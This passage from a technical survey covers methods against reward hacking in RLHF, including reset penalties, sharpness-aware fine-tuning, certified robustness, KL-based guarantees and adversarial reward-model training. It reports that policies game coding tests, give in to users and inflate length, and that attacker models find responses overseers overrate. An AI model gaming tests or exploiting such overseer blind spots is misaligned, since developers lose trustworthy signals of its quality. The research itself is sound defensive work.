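*Reference resets* periodically replace the frozen model in the KL penalty with the current policy, so the penalty starts again from zero. Ackermann and colleagues usually reset it every 200 steps.

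In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. The optimal policy after one round is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. When that policy becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A single run with the smaller coefficient $\beta/k$ has the same optimum.

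When policies learned to summarize Reddit posts, resets and a weaker fixed penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a much higher gold reward. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also helped two of the three other policies, while the third scored 82.0% with them and 82.5% without. Gradually lowering $\beta$ during training recovered only part of the gain.

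Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. At the start of each round, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. After the reward leveled off, the gradient norm, the policy's sharpness, and the overseer's loss on the policy's outputs all fell. Training in small, noisy steps is known to drift toward flat regions, so continuing after the reward stops rising may give each new round a flatter starting point. These measurements are correlational and do not isolate flatness as the cause.

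Resets require many more training steps than the explicit gradient penalty and outperformed it only in some cases. When the whole pipeline was repeated for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three different reward models, the gradient penalty did best with the two weaker ones. With the most accurate reward model, resets did better, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

### The lowest reward in a neighborhood

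When the optimizer can differentiate through the overseer, it can look for sharp peaks around each output directly. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* does this for image generators that learn by reward backpropagation. The method, RSA-FT, replaces an image's score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of the image:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right).$$

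The approximation takes a single gradient step that lowers the score, like one step of an adversarial attack. For small $\rho$, the result is about $r(x) - \rho\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert$, so an image's score falls in proportion to how steep the reward is around it. At $\rho = 0.01$, the value the researchers chose, an image with a score of 5 and a gradient of length 300 drops to 2. An image with a score of 4 and a gradient of length 20 drops only to 3.8, so it now ranks higher.

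RSA-FT also looks for the worst case among nearby settings of the generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert}.$$

At each training step, it calculates both changes, scores the altered image from the altered generator, and updates the generator's original weights to raise that score. This doesn't require retraining the overseer.

To test the link between sharpness and hacking, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using DRaFT and a preference model called HPSv2. Throughout training, they measured sharpness as how far the score fell within the neighborhood of each image. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two preference models not used in training. However, the measurements all come from the same training process, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be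 correlated. The correlations fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence that sharpness caused the loss of quality.

Adding RSA-FT to an existing method is a more direct test. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, a set of test prompts.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
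| DRaFT | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT with RSA-FT | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 | 21.34 | 0.477 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 31.16 | 21.52 | 0.540 |

Without RSA-FT, DRaFT and AlignProp showed mild reward hacking, with a higher training reward but a lower PickScore than the untrained model. RSA-FT reversed the drop for both and improved every held-out score in the table. It also helped on three larger image generators, though the gains were usually smaller.

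But RSA-FT also raised the training reward. A method that only blocked exploits would probably lower that reward or leave it unchanged. AlignProp gained the most, and it had made little progress on the training reward without RSA-FT, so some of the improvement probably comes from better optimization. The held-out scores also come from learned models of human preference, which may share errors with HPSv2. In a study of 17 people, participants preferred the RSA-FT images overall, but the researchers say the study was too small to be conclusive.

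### Smoothing the overseer itself

Gradient penalties and RSA-FT steer the policy away from an overseer's sharp peaks, but a developer can instead train an overseer to have fewer of them. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, which also made them more robust to other kinds of rewriting. On a difficult set of chat comparisons, this training roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by rewriting. It did not help on safety prompts, which were probably missing from the training data. When a language model judged the outputs, those chosen with the smoother reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with a standard one. *reWordBench* also notes that robustness is useless without quality, since an overseer that gave every response the same score would be perfectly robust.

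Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization to the reward model's internal representations. The score is the product of a weight vector $W$ and the hidden state $h(x,y)$, the network's final representation of the prompt and response:

$$r(x,y) = \lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h(x,y)\rVert\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps rewarding wider gaps even after a pair is in the right order. Widening a gap from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. In the experiments, the length of $W$ stayed close to 1, so the reward models widened the gaps by pushing hidden states further apart. The lengths of the hidden states became widely dispersed and shifted on unfamiliar responses, which made the scores there less reliable.

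The proposed remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization*, adds the squared average of all the scores in a training batch $B$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,c}) + r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big]\right)^2,$$

where $y_{i,c}$ and $y_{i,r}$ are the chosen and rejected responses to prompt $x_i$. Hong and colleagues explain the term as a penalty on extreme scores, but the formula penalizes only the batch average. Scores of +10 and −10 cancel out, and the term pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. Over many random batches, it mostly discourages the model from scoring both responses to one prompt high and both responses to another low, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves unrestricted.

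Whatever the mechanism, hidden-state lengths varied much less with the regularization term. Reward models trained with it agreed best with a gold reward model in all four tests, including tests on new prompts and on responses from language models absent from the training data. In the second half of policy training, gold reward kept rising with the regularized reward model but stalled with the standard one.

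The results on larger models are mixed. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, a moderate penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 52.1%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 85.0%, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.2%. The policy trained on the regularized reward model wrote responses 39% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. Completely removing the effect of score size made reward models worse than the standard ones, so score size evidently carries some useful information.

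### Overseers that are flat and wrong

None of these methods corrects an error that covers a broad region. If an overseer overrates every long answer, or every confident one, small changes to the answer barely affect its score. The linear overseer from the earlier example has the same slope everywhere, so a gradient penalty can't steer the policy toward a flatter region, even though most of the proxy's rise comes from the overseer's error.

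The process reward model that gave a one-sentence response the maximum score probably had a flat error of this kind, since many similar sentences would score just as well. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient penalty could even cause reward hacking if a proxy has flat but incorrect maxima, and that a low gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring. They saw no such case in their experiments.

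### When low variance slows learning

Flattening an overseer too much also has a cost. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied *reward variance*, the variance of the overseer's scores across the responses a policy writes to the same prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, the advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

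$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

This applies to both true and proxy reward, however accurate the overseer is. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them, which determine the variance.

Suppose a policy writes two versions of a right answer and two of a wrong one. If an overseer scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores have a variance of 0.16. An overseer that scores them 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.48 ranks them equally well, but the variance is 400 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about 7 times longer. An algorithm that divides advantages by their standard deviation would remove this difference but also magnify any noise in the closely spaced scores.

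To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models and with the gold reward. One artificial reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It raised gold reward much more slowly than a reward model with a variance of 0.63 that ranked just 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The comparison covered only a few reward models, including the artificial one, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

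A smooth overseer can still have high variance, because it can give similar outputs similar scores while its scores vary widely across everything the policy writes. The overseer in the example that scores both right answers 0.9 and both wrong ones 0.1 is smooth across paraphrases and has high variance. If it instead gave 0.9 to one right and one wrong answer because of their wording, its variance would be the same, but training would reinforce the wording. High variance speeds up learning whether or not the overseer is right. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy also produced the largest rise in proxy reward but, because it was inaccurate, not in gold reward.

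## Certified robustness and what a certificate covers

A certificate proves that no change to a given input within a certain distance, called the *certified radius*, can alter the model's decision. Failed attacks cannot prove this. Researchers developed certificates mainly for image classifiers and later adapted them to text.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a certified radius. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, runs the classifier, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the answer cannot change within a distance of

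$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The proof works because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, which limits how many votes can change for any classifier. A larger $\sigma$ increases the overlap but also makes the inputs harder to recognize, which lowers $p_A$.

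Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling and holds only with high probability. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, $p_A$ exceeds 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$. If 100,000 copies all produce the same answer, the radius rises only to 1.91.

### Lipschitz networks

Some networks come with a certificate that needs no sampling. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the limit on how fast the outputs can change. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the decision cannot change within a distance of

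$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

A single run of the network is enough to compute the margin, but keeping $L$ small is difficult. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 24 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 17,000 for the whole network, which makes the certificate too small to be useful. Designers therefore hold every layer's constant at 1 or below. They can do this approximately by adding a penalty to the training loss, or exactly by building each weight matrix from a formula that guarantees the limit or using an optimizer that never leaves the set of permitted matrices.

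Without such a limit, a large margin is weak evidence of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

Randomized smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constraint. If a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the average gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however erratic the original was. The gap between the values for the top two classes therefore shrinks at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$ as the input moves, and dividing the gap by that rate gives the certified radius $R$.

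The same argument works for scores. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, smoothing certifies averages of bounded functions, so it could apply to an overseer whose scores are mapped into the range from 0 to 1. If a response has a smoothed score of $s$, no input within distance $d$ of it can have a smoothed score above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s) + d/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a response with a smoothed score of 0.3 could reach at most 0.68 within a distance of 0.5.

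Lipschitz networks are harder to use as overseers. Almost all reward models and judges are transformers, and the attention layers in a standard transformer have no finite Lipschitz constant, because attention multiplies the input by itself. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A certificate can also be wrong if the software that computes it is flawed. One program certified 98.42% of a set of test images at a radius of 1.58, yet adversarial examples existed within that radius.

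### Certificates for text

Text has no natural Euclidean distance, so certificates usually measure a change by the number of words changed. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of smoothing that hides random words instead of adding noise. The classifier runs on many copies of a text, each with different random words masked, and returns the most common answer. A changed word can affect the answer only on copies where it isn't masked.

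If a text has $n$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and an attacker changes $c$, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

In the simplest version of the certificate, the answer is safe if $p_A - \Delta > 0.5$. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each copy shows 4. One changed word gives $\Delta = 0.2$, so $p_A$ must be above 0.7. Two changed words raise that threshold to 0.87. Three give $\Delta = 0.51$, so even a unanimous vote is not enough.

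Zhang and colleagues improved the vote by asking the language model to fill in the masked words before classifying the text. They tested certificates for changes to between 1% and 10% of the words, on movie-review sentiment and news topics. At 5%, the share of texts that the model classified correctly with a certificate was 11.5% higher for the reviews and 26.3% higher for the news than with masking alone.

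A reader can often guess a news topic from a few words, but usually needs the whole argument to grade it. If a judge votes on copies of a 500-word response with 90% of the words masked, it sees only 50 words per vote. Certifying its verdict against five changed words would require that verdict to win more than 91% of the votes.

Later certificates allow other kinds of edits. *CluCERT* (2025) covers synonym substitution, and Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate that covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to certifying a judge. It prompts a language model to act as a safety detector and certifies how many tokens or characters of a harmful request can change without the detector missing it. On a standard set of harmful requests, the certified limits were fairly close to an estimate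 of how much a request can change before its meaning changes.

Each of those certificates used a million samples. Certifying every verdict this way in one of Wang's 9,600-response training runs would take 9.6 billion calls to the judge. No published certificate appears to cover a judge's preference between two responses, or edits to a response that a reward model scores.

### Certifying the sign of an advantage

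*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a certified radius to the reward model's weights instead of its input. Its method, SignCert-PO, measures how much those weights would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. If a small change is enough, training relies less on that response.

The calculation is simple because a reward model's last layer is linear. The score is $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the network's final representation of the response. Subtracting the group's average gives the advantage

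$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average representation. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\tau$ changes the advantage by at most $\tau\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, so the smallest change that can bring it to zero has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO assumes that the last layer may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ and replaces each advantage with its least favorable value under that assumption. This multiplies the advantage by a weight of $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the radius. For an advantage of 0.3 and a distance of 2 from the average representation, the radius is $0.3/2 = 0.15$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the weight is two thirds and the advantage becomes 0.2.

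If the radius is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the weight is negative. With the same distance and $\varepsilon$, an advantage of 0.06 has a radius of 0.03 and becomes −0.04, so training makes the response slightly less likely instead of more likely. Ono and colleagues deliberately set $\varepsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of responses, between 10% and 50% in their tests, has a negative weight. This makes $\varepsilon$ a tuning choice, not an estimate of how wrong the reward model is.

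The certificate is exact for changes to the last layer, but the radius for changes to the whole network is never larger and may be much smaller. The last-layer radius is still useful for ranking responses. When the researchers added noise to all of the reward model's weights, this radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same.

The experiments used TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts to summarize, and AlpacaFarm, which contains general instructions. As in the gold-reward experiment by Gao and colleagues, a stronger model labeled the training comparisons and judged the results. The four baselines were an unprotected variant of GRPO; an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement; BSPO, which tries to keep the policy to responses the starting policy might have written; and AdvPO, which penalizes uncertain rewards. The numbers below are win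 rates against reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before training | No protection | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
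| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though its lead was small for the 3-billion-parameter policies. Several baseline results come from a single run. The ensemble used smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but an ensemble of full-size models did no better with the smallest policy. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the scores are probably higher than a developer without a gold reward would get.

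SignCert-PO helped the smallest policy most, and much of that gain came from avoiding a late collapse. Without protection, that policy peaked at 55.8% during training and ended at 21.0%. A simpler version of SignCert-PO, which used only the size of the advantage and ignored the distance in the denominator, reached 54.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from discounting small advantages. SignCert-PO also collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak.

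Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. When the researchers trained the smallest policy's reward model on 20 times as much data, the reward model overfitted, and every setting of SignCert-PO did worse than training without protection. At one setting, the reward model ranked the policy's responses correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% without protection, but the policy's win rate was 43%, compared with 64% without protection. These were single runs, but they suggest that the method can keep a policy where its reward model is accurate without improving its responses.

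### Stability and correctness

A certificate shows that a decision is stable, but a stable decision can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an input remains confidently wrong throughout the certified neighborhood. If an overseer gives a bad response a high score, a certificate for that score proves that many similar responses also score well, and having so many of them makes the exploit easier for a policy to find.

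SignCert-PO has the same limitation. In the earlier example with four responses, the overrated third response had an advantage of +0.625 instead of −0.5. If its representation is at a distance of 2 from the group's average, its radius is 0.31, and at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it keeps 84% of its undeserved advantage. The method can catch a large error only if the response's representation is far enough from the average.

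The other mismatch is that a certificate covers small edits, while a policy can write something completely different. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it limits changes in probability, not wording. Suppose a policy raises the frequency of a flawed style from 0.1% to 10% of its responses. The KL divergence is only 0.37, even though a response in the flawed style may share no sentences with the one it replaced.

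### Guarantees over a KL budget

A useful guarantee for an overseer would cover every policy that training could reach. For a KL budget $\kappa$, it would state that every policy $\pi$ with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \kappa$ satisfies

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\ge\; \text{gain in proxy reward} - B(\kappa),$$

where $B(\kappa)$ is the most that the overseer's errors can add to the proxy's gain within the budget. Theorems of this form exist.

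Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a short proof of one. If the overseer's error, meaning proxy minus gold reward, always lies in a range of width $M$, then

$$B(\kappa) = M\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

If an overseer is never off by more than 0.1 in either direction, $M$ is 0.2. At a budget of 0.08, errors can account for at most 0.04 of any rise in proxy reward, so if proxy reward rises by 0.15, gold reward must rise by at least 0.11. If all one knows is that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $M$ is 2 and $B(\kappa)$ is at least twice the largest proxy gain that the budget allows, so the bound cannot guarantee any rise in gold reward.

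An inequality from Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, leads to a sharper version. Mroueh uses it mainly to show that reward can't rise faster than the square root of the KL divergence, but it also applies to the overseer's error. If the error on the starting policy's responses has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, then

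$$B(\kappa) = s\sqrt{2\kappa}.$$

An error confined to a range of width $M$ always meets this condition with $s = M/2$, which gives Wahi's bound again.

The earlier flawed style, which appears once in a thousand responses and scores one point too high, shows that this bound can be tight but is hard to use. The smallest valid $s$ for that error is 0.27, over eight times its ordinary standard deviation of 0.03, because the condition is sensitive to rare errors. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 6.4 and writes the style 96% of the time. Under the bound, errors can add at most 0.96 points, and they add almost exactly that much. But a developer who checked 100 of the starting policy's responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no flawed ones, and might conclude that $s$ was zero.

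The bound is also loose when the KL budget is large. In the tests of SignCert-PO, the smallest unprotected policy reached its highest gold reward at a KL divergence of about 100. At that divergence, the bound for the flawed style is 3.8 points, although the error can never add more than one point. The budget is also an average over prompts, so a policy with a low average KL divergence can still change completely on a few of them.

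A smaller divergence does not always mean a smaller error. In an example from Wahi, the proxy overstates the reward of a policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 by 0.40, but overstates the reward of one with a divergence of 0.280 by only 0.15, because the second policy moved away from the output that the proxy overrates.

### Guarantees from correlation

A different kind of theorem needs only the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the starting policy's outputs, which a developer can estimate from a sample with trusted labels. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that a correlated proxy with a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation $\rho$.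 With both rewards measured in standard deviations on the starting policy's outputs, and $g$ for the gain in proxy reward,

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\ge\; \rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare outputs common. For the optimal policy in the flawed-style example, the KL divergence is 6.4 and the chi-squared divergence is 914. The theorem covers every policy that produces only outputs the starting policy could have produced.

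The guarantee weakens quickly as $n$ grows in best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose the proxy scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution and their correlation with gold reward is 0.9. Choosing the best of 16 responses raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 7.3, and the theorem guarantees that gold reward rises by at least 0.70 standard deviations. With 1,000 responses, the proxy rises by 3.24 standard deviations, but the divergence is about 499 and the theorem no longer rules out a large fall in gold reward. Guaranteeing any gain with 1,000 responses would require a correlation above 0.989.

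## Adversarial training of reward models

Adversarial training means searching for bad responses that an overseer scores highly, labeling them as bad and training the overseer on them. It is a more direct remedy than certifying the overseer, and it was the approach behind the two image defenses that held up against the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. With reward models, unlike image classifiers, someone or something also has to establish that a response found by the search really is bad.

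### The min-max objective

For an image classifier with weights $\theta$, adversarial training aims at

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,c)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on image $x$ with label $c$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The change is too small to affect what the image shows, so the correct label is still $c$.

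For a reward model, let $y^+$ be a good response to prompt $x$, and let $B(x)$ be the set of all responses that are truly worse. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y\in B(x)} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The search now looks for the bad response with the highest score. If the good response scores 1.5 and an ordinary bad one scores 0.5, the loss is 0.31. A bad response that scores 4.5 raises the loss to 3.05 and makes the gradient on the two scores about 3.5 times as large. But nobody can list the members of $B(x)$, because that would require a perfect overseer.

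*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential survey of research questions, describes a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which can't respond to attempts to game it. The survey suggests making the reward function an agent too, which would search for situations that the learner rates highly but people label as low reward. It adds that this agent would have to be more powerful than the learner "in a somewhat subtle sense", and that resistance to adversarial examples addresses only some kinds of reward hacking.

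*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) named adversarial inputs as one way an agent could exploit a learned reward. It noted that an agent usually can't give the reward model arbitrary inputs, because it has to produce the right observations through its actions. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because its output goes directly to the reward model.

### An attacker guided by a second reward model

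Bukharin and colleagues note that the 2016 survey did not implement its proposal, and that human labels would make it expensive. In Adv-RM, a low score from the second reward model takes the place of those labels. The attacker starts as an ordinary language model and learns by reinforcement learning. Let $r_1$ be the target reward model's score and $r_2$ the second model's, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward is

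$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives to the untrained policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response that scores below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one that scores above it.

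The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, a response that scores +0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model gets a reward of 30.5, while one that scores +3 and 0 gets 3. This pushes the attacker mainly toward text that the second model scores very low and the target still scores above average. With equal weights, the two responses would get 3.5 and 3, so the attacker could do almost as well with decent text that the target overrates.

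A filter then keeps only responses that are above the threshold and whose $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is about two standard deviations higher than usual for the untrained policy. Smaller disagreements between reward models predicted quality poorly.

In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the target scored it above average and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time on training prompts. Success fell to 73% without the filter, 16% without the unequal weights and zero without the threshold. Without the threshold, an attacker can earn its reward by writing text that both models score low.

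Human raters confirmed 79% to 100% of Adv-RM's attacks on three leading reward models of the time, but only 13% to 24% of attacks that swapped words for synonyms or trained a policy for too long. On the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, people confirmed 83% of Adv-RM's attacks, while a large Llama judge confirmed only 24%. The judge had to prefer the same response whichever order the responses appeared in, which lowers its count, but Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also have fooled it. If so, using a language model to label adversarial examples would miss some of the most important ones.

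### Retraining on the attacks

Each attack becomes the rejected response in a new comparison. The chosen response comes from the untrained policy and must have scored above average for that prompt under the target reward model. The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

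They then used the hardened reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on real preference data. According to separate judge models, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, the peak gold reward was only slightly higher, so Adv-RM mostly delays the decline. This helps developers who can't tell when to stop training more than those who have a reliable gold reward and can stop at the peak.

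Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%. It rose by nearly three points on difficult chat comparisons and fell by about one point on easy ones. These scores alone would have been weak evidence of the difference in training.

The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours. Ordinary training took 224, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round added another 192 GPU-hours for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model.

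Policies did best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few tricks, so thousands of its responses may illustrate the same error. Another method, which adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and random responses to other prompts, takes less compute and was strongly competitive, although training with it was less stable. The two methods could be combined.

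### Errors that two reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a bad response that both reward models score highly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested it on three familiar exploits, measuring how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its responses became, and how often it gamed the tests in coding tasks. All three behaviors can score highly on many reward models at once.

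They also built a defense that trains an attacker against an *auditor*, a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that its quality is genuine. The attacker earns the reward model's score plus a bonus when that estimate is high. When the real policy trains, its reward shrinks if the estimate is low. To separate the auditor's effect from the attacker's, the researchers also retrained the reward model on the same attacker's responses and used it without an auditor. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

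| Reward used in training | Gives in to the user | Average length (tokens) | Games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new attacker | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed 60% of the increase in giving in to users, 72% of the increase in length and 39% of the increase in test gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those biases. Retraining on a different attacker's responses gained only about four more points on the two behavioral measures.

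The auditor made a larger difference. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the auditor works throughout training. But the auditor's weights are also frozen while the policy trains, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too. Its advantage may instead come from the information it uses. Among high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, whereas the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's internal state evidently contained information about exploitation that its score did not reflect.

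*HARVE* (2026) uses that internal information without retraining anything. From a small set of matched good and hacked responses, it finds directions in the reward model's internal representation that are associated with hacking. It then removes the part of the final scoring vector that points along them. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the edit would be

$$w' = w - (w\cdot u)\,u.$$

In the earlier linear example, where $w = v + e$, choosing $u$ exactly along the error $e$ would leave $w' = v$, a perfect overseer. If $u$ had a cosine of 0.9 with $e$ and no component along $v$, the error would shrink from length 2 to about 0.87. An estimate that overlapped with $v$ would also remove some of the true reward. On 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of hacking, *HARVE* improved the robustness of eight reward models and did better than fine-tuning them. These tests compared prepared responses,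 so they don't show how long the edited models would stay accurate while a policy is optimized against them.

### Training on edits and inserted text

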